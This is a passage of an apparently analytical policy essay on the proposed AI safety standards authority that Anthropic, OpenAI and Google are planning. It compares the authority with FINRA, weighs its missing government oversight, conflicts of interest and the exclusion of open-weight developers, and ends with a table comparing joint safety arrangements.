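Under either proposal, a public official would have made the final decision. By then, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had begun to meet. etnet's *【ＡＩ】Anthropic、OpenAI及Google擬合作成立AI產業安全標準機構* (2026) reports that their working group had met several times since July. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the talks started before Amodei published his September essay on slowing down, so the essay cannot have prompted them, though it made them harder to keep private.

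The White House considered a regulator that government and industry would run together, and officials drafted an executive order for it. 李, citing people familiar with the matter, reports that the order stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it. Stan relays a different explanation, that the draft did not win enough support inside the administration. Both may be true, since officials could have backed away because the two executives objected.

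The White House then reportedly told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved. An official with three incompatible proposals may learn more by first asking the firms to resolve their technical differences. But the request removed the pressure that makes firms compromise. Harter advised agencies to keep working toward a decision while the parties negotiate. Here, the government would wait for the parties, so any firm that opposed regulation could prevent it by continuing to disagree.

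The request also reached only three companies. Meta and Nvidia had helped to stop the order without having to propose an alternative. If they had been negotiating a federal rule, they might have had to accept a compromise to avoid a worse one, but now they could leave the others to write standards that might never apply to Meta or Nvidia.

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with its two rivals on a standards body, according to The Straits Times. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said the cooperation had been going on for several weeks and compared it to aviation, where competitors have worked together on safety for decades. The comparison is encouraging but leaves out the government agency that decides whether an aircraft may fly. Sam Altman said he would welcome a federal framework, but that the leading developers had to set up a standards body even without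 government support.

### What the Authority would do

The Authority would define how developers should carry out safety promises they had already made, in addition to its work on testing, incident reports and auditors. This could be its most useful task, because the White House accord sets no common way to judge whether its signatories have kept their promises.

Some members of the working group want the Authority to run its own tests because they doubt that the federal testing center has the resources to run increasingly complicated ones. The two bodies may find more together if each uses its own questions. But if the Authority has much more money than the federal center, developers may treat the Authority's verdict as the one that matters, and the government would then depend on an industry body to interpret tests of the industry's models.

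The candidates for senior posts would give the Authority some standing outside the three firms. According to 李, the working group had discussed Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, who headed the White House science office under President Biden, for posts such as chief executive or chair. It had also discussed Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises the federal center and sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation, as scientific advisers. The group had not yet approached some of the people on its list.

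Some of these choices would create conflicts of interest. METR evaluates models for both OpenAI and Anthropic, and the Authority would certify evaluators, so Barnes would need to stay out of decisions about METR and its competitors. Christiano could help the Authority and the federal center avoid duplicating work, but people would reasonably ask how he would treat a bad result for an OpenAI model. The field has few experts, so the Authority probably can't avoid all such conflicts. It could publish them and say who decides when an adviser has to step aside.

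### Who may be left out

The Authority would write the benchmarks that determine which models count as frontier models and therefore need assessment. Meta and many developers of open-weight models were not expected to be in the first round, though the standards could later cover their models if those became capable enough. The working group had not decided who could become a member.

Starting with the most capable models makes sense, and a small group can agree faster. But the founders would be writing tests for future competitors who have no say in them. For example, a standard could require developers to be able to withdraw a model after release. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic can withdraw models they run on their own computers, but a developer cannot withdraw a model once it has published the weights. Such a rule may well be justified, since a model that can't be withdrawn is more dangerous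 if a test has missed something. Open-weight developers should still take part in the discussions so they can explain what they could do instead.

One person who had been involved with the Frontier Model Forum was sceptical of the plan, telling The Information that a new body might not solve the problem and that companies and policymakers sometimes create one to answer public worry. All three founders of the Authority already belong to the Forum, which writes safety guidance, and this overlap supports the sceptical view. A second body would be better justified if it could do what the Forum does not, such as certify auditors or penalise a firm that hides an incident. In September it was still undecided whether the Authority could penalise anyone.

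### FINRA without the government

The three companies took FINRA as their model, but FINRA's authority comes largely from the law. An American brokerage firm that deals with the public generally has to belong to FINRA, which can fine or expel its members. The industry does much of the regulating through FINRA, but the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, oversees it. The Commission must approve most of FINRA's rules before they take effect, can change them, and hears appeals from firms that FINRA has punished.

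The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* describes the planned Authority as a body without government oversight. The Authority would not need an agency's approval for its standards, and no law would require developers to join or stay. If a developer disliked a test, it could leave, so the other members would have to either weaken the test or lose that developer. Members would also have less reason to write strict tests, because no agency could reject their tests as too lax.

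The founders can fairly reply that they asked for federal oversight first and the administration did not provide it. They can also point out that private standards don't prevent a government from acting later. Congress could still give an agency the power to reject the Authority's work, and the EU's AI Office can already decide whether a developer that follows the Authority's tests has met its duties under European law. The AI Office might therefore end up overseeing the Authority in practice.

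But the longer the Authority works alone, the harder it becomes to change what it has built. Suppose it publishes a standard in early 2027 and Congress creates an agency two years later. By then the firms will have bought equipment, trained staff and signed contracts with auditors to meet the private standard. They will argue, with some justification, that a different standard would waste this investment. If a public agency sent an observer from the start, as officials did with the airbag group, it would be easier for the government to use the standard later, without any new law.

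OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published on 21 September, called for common measurements and ways of reporting incidents across countries. Rai reports that the company wanted to measure how far AI systems were taking over AI research, and to define how people should supervise that work. OpenAI added that the standards should not automatically become licensing rules, and that each government should decide how to use them. This is compatible with governments keeping their authority, although OpenAI is also lobbying them by saying which use it opposes.

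### Where the plans stood in December

It is unclear whether the Authority existed by early December 2026. An aggregator reported in October that the Authority had formally launched, but until one of the founders confirms this, it seems safer to treat it as a plan.

OpenAI was still proposing shared safety standards at the end of November. In its *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman suggested, as a starting point, limits on how far AI may surpass people, which could rise as safety methods improve, and a requirement to show that safeguards are good enough before passing each threshold of ability. They wanted the standards to be shared so that cautious firms would not be put "at a competitive disadvantage", as quoted in Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*.

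This is the assurance problem described earlier, but the proposal goes well beyond a common test method. Developers would agree not to build something until they had shown it was safe, and someone would have to decide whether they had. Altman and Brockman accepted that interpreting the standards would require judgement. If the developers control the body that decides, its hardest case will come when a founder with billions of dollars invested in a new model wants to pass a threshold. A public agency would also face heavy lobbying, but the founder couldn't threaten to leave it.

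The White House accord had more definite dates. The White House said the signatories had agreed to form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, according to *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, a December Reuters report in The Standard. They committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and their board committees would aim to review compliance by the same date. The companies would thus choose auditors before the Authority had certified any, and it might later reject an auditor that a founder was already paying.

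Ten developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Cohere, made separate promises in the Paris declaration of November. According to BetaKit, they agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warning of dangers and shut down systems that go wrong. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments had not signed. OpenAI and Anthropic now have commitments under the accord, the declaration, the European code and the Frontier Model Forum. If the definitions of "independent testing" differ, a firm can meet the easiest one and claim to have met them all. The proposed Authority could prevent this if its definition were stricter than the easiest one already in use.

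### The arrangements against the conditions

The table covers the four arrangements whose main purpose is joint work. "Unknown" means that public information isn't enough to answer the question, and the entries on ripeness and room to negotiate are judgements.

| | 2025 cross-test | Frontier Model Forum | Cross-testing contract | Standards Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status in early December 2026 | Finished | Operating | Unknown whether signed | Planned, launch unconfirmed |
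| Retained authority | None, as no agency received the results | None, as members decide what to follow | None in the reported terms | None planned in the United States |
| Ripeness | High for finding flaws, low for a common pass mark | High for guidance and warnings | High for finding flaws | Strong pressure, but immature tests of agents and no deadline |
| Mutual commitment | Both firms delivered and published | A signed agreement, but compliance unknown | Reportedly binding, duties and penalties unknown | Unknown |
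| Room to negotiate | Wide, because little was at stake | Wide, because guidance is optional | Probably enough for access, unknown for publication | Unknown |
| Lawful cooperation | Low risk, with released models | Low risk for technical warnings | Low to moderate risk | Depends on whether standards limit releases |
| Participation | Two firms | Six firms | Two firms negotiated | Three firms negotiated |
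| Agreement | To test and publish, with no common method | Guidance and an information-sharing agreement | Unknown | Unknown |
| Uptake by an agency | None known | Unknown | None known | None known |
| Effect on safety or knowledge | Some new knowledge, effect on models unknown | A widely used virology test, effect on models unknown | Unknown | None yet |
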